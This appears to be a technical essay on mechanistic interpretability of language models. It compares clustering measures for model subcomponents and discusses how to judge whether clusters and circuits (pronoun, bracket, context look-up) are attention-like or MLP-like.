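Nobody knows the correct clusters for the 67-million-parameter language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, so Mayner measured how well each grouping compresses the model. The test keeps a few clusters at first, then adds more, and measures at each stage how far the model's predictions are from the original ones. A smaller area under the curve of these differences means that the clusters preserve more of the model's behaviour. The text came without document labels, so Mayner couldn't guarantee that training and test passages came from different documents, as the original plan required. The published comparison uses an amended plan that separates the data by exact sequence.

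With 1,024 clusters, a number chosen on separate validation text, coactivation did best. The area was 0.013 larger for tangent-field and 0.011 larger for full K-FAC than for coactivation, and both intervals were well away from zero.

Mayner then tested two behaviours, closing brackets and choosing possessive pronouns. For each grouping, Mayner selected the relevant clusters and measured how much the probability of the right token fell without them, and how much of it they restored when only they were active. On "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", which should continue with "her", the coactivation clusters restored 99.9 percent of the gap, while those from the other two measures restored almost nothing. Removing the coactivation clusters lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 for the others.

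The size of that drop is a reason for caution. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give "her" a log-probability of about −10.8, and the model did worse than that once the coactivation clusters were removed. Removing them also hurt the model's predictions on unrelated text more than removing the other clusters did. The selected clusters may therefore include components that the model needs for all text, along with those that handle pronouns.

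This experiment supports using coactivation to divide up a real model, including its attention layers. But it tested several selected clusters together, so it doesn't show that any one cluster contains a complete attention mechanism. One cluster could contain the mechanism's pieces at the source position and another its pieces at the destination.

### Counting attention pieces

The easiest way to label a cluster is to count where its members come from. Take a made-up cluster with four attention subcomponents, each with a mean importance of 0.1, and two MLP subcomponents, each with a mean importance of 0.8. By count, it is $4/6 = 67$ percent attention. Weighted by importance, it is

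$$\frac{4 \times 0.1}{4 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.4}{2.0} = 20 \text{ percent.}$$

The same cluster is mostly attention on one measure and mostly MLP on the other, and neither percentage shows whether it moves information between positions. Suppose the four attention subcomponents are one each from the query, key, value and output matrices. The percentages would be the same whether these subcomponents make a head attend to the previous word or to its own position. The cluster moves information between positions in the first case but may move none in the second.

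The averages also don't show how importance varies across tokens. A subcomponent with a mean importance of 0.1 could be essential on a tenth of tokens or matter slightly on all of them. If the four attention subcomponents are essential on the same tenth, the cluster could be strongly attention-like on those tokens and MLP-like on the rest.

A cluster's count of attention subcomponents also has to be compared with a baseline. In layer 1 of the small model, 386 of the 848 active subcomponents belong to attention matrices, so a random cluster from that layer would be about 46 percent attention on average. A cluster that is 67 percent attention has only about one and a half times that share.

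#### Published counts for whole circuits

The closest published measure applies to circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt, they kept the 10 percent of heads and MLP blocks that mattered most. They defined a task's circuit as the heads and blocks kept for at least half of the prompts, and measured how much of each circuit consisted of MLP blocks.

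In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4 percent of the parts but up to 41 percent of a circuit. Under one of the two methods for estimating importance, MLP blocks made up 93.5 and 98.5 percent of the circuits in the two Gemma-2 models. Yet two of the six tasks require the model to find a name or color in the prompt, which it can't do without attention.

The number and size of the parts help explain the Gemma figures. Gemma-2-2B has 234 parts at this level, including 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10 percent is about 23 parts. If a circuit of that size is nearly all MLP blocks, it must include most of the model's MLP blocks, whatever the task. An MLP block, with its thousands of neurons, is also much larger than a head, so it is more likely to matter for any given prompt.

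The count also depends on the method used to measure importance. The two methods' importance rankings were only weakly correlated (a rank correlation of 0.36). On a scale from 0 to 1, their circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Removing another task's circuit did about as much harm as removing a task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, the parts common to all the tasks were mostly MLP blocks, and the few heads among them had general-purpose roles. A high MLP share therefore probably reflects the parts that all the tasks share more than how the model solves a particular one.

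*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) counts the components that contribute directly to individual predictions. Attention supplies 22 percent of them in GPT-2 and 40 percent in Gemma-3 1B, and its share in three other models falls between these figures. According to the paper, the components that contribute directly to a prediction may not be the ones that determine it. If an early head retrieves a word and a late neuron turns it into a prediction, the neuron counts as the direct contributor. Most of the components in these sets also appeared for only one prediction, so attention's share for one prompt may not hold for another.

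*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) compares the two layer types by importance instead of by count. It destroys either the attention or the MLP layer in a block of GPT-2, by rounding that layer's weights very coarsely, and measures how far the predictions shift. In the first and last blocks, destroying the attention layer shifts the predictions more than four times as much as destroying the MLP layer. In blocks 2 to 4 the MLP layer matters more, and in blocks 5 to 9 neither matters much.

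The paper describes the first block's attention as building context, but the damage alone doesn't establish that. One head in that layer of GPT-2 small, L0H3, has a nearly diagonal attention pattern, meaning it attends mostly to the current token, so some of what the model loses could be processing of that token. The damage shows how much the model relies on the layer, but finding out what the layer contributes would take further tests.

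### Heads and next-token neurons

Counting treats a mechanism as mainly attention-like or mainly MLP-like, but many mechanisms need both types of subcomponent. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) describes a simple case in GPT-2 and Pythia models, in which attention heads detect a context and activate a neuron that predicts a particular word.

They began with "next-token neurons", whose output weights point strongly in the direction of one token. When such a neuron is highly active, its token tends to become the model's top prediction. They took 40 of these neurons from each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large and, for each, found 20 texts that activated it strongly. To find which heads activated a neuron, they computed the inner product of each head's output with the neuron's input weights. A head counted as active on a text if this product was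 more than two standard deviations above the average for all heads.

Different heads switched on the same neuron in different contexts. For the neuron that predicts "as", one head was active in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as". For the neuron that predicts "number", one head was active for rankings, as in "peaked at number one", and another for identification numbers, as in "passport number".

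To predict the second "as" in "as early as", the model must use the first "as". A head can move information about that word to the position of "early", and the neuron then predicts the next word using only the vector at that position. Under the definition used here, the head is attention-like and the neuron is MLP-like, even though the neuron's activity depends on an earlier word.

The evidence for specific heads is weaker than these examples suggest. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 explain when each head was active, then use only that explanation to predict the head's activity on new texts. The average score was 0.575 for GPT-2 Large, only slightly above the 0.558 for randomly chosen neurons, although smaller GPT-2 models scored up to 0.65. Removing a head lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on texts where the head was active, which supports the causal account. But the drop was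 small, perhaps because other heads had the same effect or compensated for the loss.

The "number" neuron also poses a problem for clustering, because VPD's algorithm puts each subcomponent in exactly one cluster. If two heads feed the same neuron in different contexts, the algorithm can put the neuron's pieces with one of the heads, which leaves the other head's mechanism without its final step. It can also merge all three, which combines two separate mechanisms, or leave the neuron on its own, which leaves two clusters of heads with no prediction attached. The cluster's label would depend on which option gave the shortest description.

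### The pronoun circuit

Bushnaq and colleagues traced a similar division of labour through the weights of their small model. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" by two main routes. One carries gender forward from "princess" through attention. In the other, an MLP layer detects the verb at "lost" and raises the probability of pronouns.

Keeping as few subcomponents as possible while still predicting "her" left these six:

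| Subcomponent | Position | What it contributes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 MLP, first matrix | "princess" | Responds to the word | MLP-like |
| Layer 0 MLP, second matrix | "princess" | Writes a signal related to women | MLP-like |
| Layer 3 attention, value | "princess" | Reads that signal so that attention can carry it | Attention-like |
| Layer 3 attention, output | "lost" | Raises the probability of "her" | Attention-like |
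| Layer 2 MLP, first matrix | "lost" | Detects a verb | MLP-like |
| Layer 2 MLP, second matrix | "lost" | Raises the probability of pronouns | MLP-like |

One-third of the set's subcomponents are in attention layers. But the four subcomponents in the gender route work together to bring a cue from another position, while the two in the verb route don't use such a cue. A single label for the whole set would have to be "attention-like", since the prediction at "lost" depends on "princess". That label would be accurate but not very useful, because almost any circuit that uses an earlier word would get it, however much of its work happened in MLP layers.

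The verb detector also responds to more than the word at its position. In "I'd like to do something like this", it responds strongly to the first "like", which is a verb, and weakly to the second, which isn't. The detector is still MLP-like, because earlier layers must have added the information about the surrounding words.

The set contains no query or key subcomponents. Without them, attention spreads evenly over the available positions, so some of it still reaches "princess". The model uses a key subcomponent that is important on almost every token, as part of its general previous-token behaviour. The members of the set alone don't show how the information gets from "princess" to "lost".

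The six subcomponents alone predict "her" with probability 0.895, compared with 0.586 for the original model. But when the researchers searched for damaging combinations of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A larger set of 150, chosen to withstand such a search, kept it at 0.443. The six can produce the answer, but they leave out much of the computation, such as whatever suppresses competing predictions, so a count based on them is weak evidence about the full circuit.

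#### Princess and prince

The researchers repeated the analysis with "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his". This is close to the swap test. Of the 150 subcomponents in the first circuit, 95 also appeared at the same positions in the second. These included the verb route, which fits its MLP-like label. The subcomponents that carry femaleness forward were missing, as expected if they fetch the gender of the earlier word.

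The comparison is an imperfect test. Each set came from a separate optimisation, with a slightly different penalty on size, so a subcomponent could be missing from one set for reasons unrelated to the prompt. A subcomponent can also appear in both sets and still be attention-like, as the general previous-token machinery does.

The two genders don't work symmetrically. The smallest set for the prince prompt also had six pieces, and its gender route was less specific because it included pieces that respond in both male and female contexts. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only those six pieces, the model predicted "his". They suggest that "his" is the default unless something contradicts it. If so, the absence of a female cue affects the prediction for "prince", and a score that adds up contributions from other positions would miss this effect.

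### The bracket circuit

Given "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. The circuit has 158 subcomponents, many of them for various closing delimiters. Here, groups of subcomponents were removed from the original model, which gives better evidence of what each group does.

| Removed from the model | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| Layer 1 attention, output pieces at "v" | 0.015 |
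| Layer 2 attention, output pieces at "v" | 0.020 |
| Layer 3 attention, output pieces at "v" except one | 0.498 |
| One MLP piece in layer 3 | 0.158 |
| One MLP piece in layer 2 | 0.243 |
| Both MLP pieces | 0.046 |

Attention in layers 1 and 2 fetches the cue. The layer 1 heads bring information forward from "<", partly through the general previous-token mechanism and partly through one that attends to punctuation and other boundaries. That information helps trigger a layer 2 query for an opening delimiter, so a query subcomponent in layer 2 is already using information from another position when it helps choose where to attend. The two MLP pieces then turn the cue into a prediction of ">".

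Removing either the layer 2 attention pieces or the MLP pieces leaves the model able to predict that a closing delimiter comes next, but not which one. For example, removing the attention pieces raises the probability of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. An experimenter who looked only at the predictions could conclude that the two groups do the same job. Changing "<" while holding fixed the vector that each layer reads at "v" would distinguish the two groups.

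The ablation method also affected how important attention looked. Removing the layer 1 attention pieces from the 158-piece circuit, with the other, supposedly unimportant subcomponents switched off, left the probability of ">" at about 1, as if layer 1 attention did nothing. With the same pieces removed, a search for damaging combinations of the other subcomponents lowered the probability to 0.021, close to the result in the original model. An importance-weighted score based on the first method would have given these attention pieces almost no weight.

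The layer 3 exception in the table is an output subcomponent that the researchers describe as a kind of bias. Removing it destroys the prediction, probably because it sets the usual size of the signals that later parts receive. It sits in an attention matrix and is very important, so it would greatly raise a cluster's importance-weighted attention share, but there is no evidence that it brings in anything about "<".

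VPD's algorithm finds two clusters in this circuit. The angle-bracket cluster has three value subcomponents from layers 1 and 2. The other has four members, two of them value subcomponents from layer 2, and responds to a wider range of opening marks, such as curly braces and quotation marks. The angle-bracket cluster is 100 percent attention by location. In this prompt it is also attention-like in function, since heads in both layers carry its signal from "<" to "v". But it contains no query, key or output subcomponents, so nothing inside it determines where that signal goes. If a head attended from "<" to itself, the same three subcomponents would only pass along information already there. Labelling the cluster therefore requires the attention weights and the subcomponents at "v" that receive its signal, and VPD's algorithm puts those subcomponents in other clusters.
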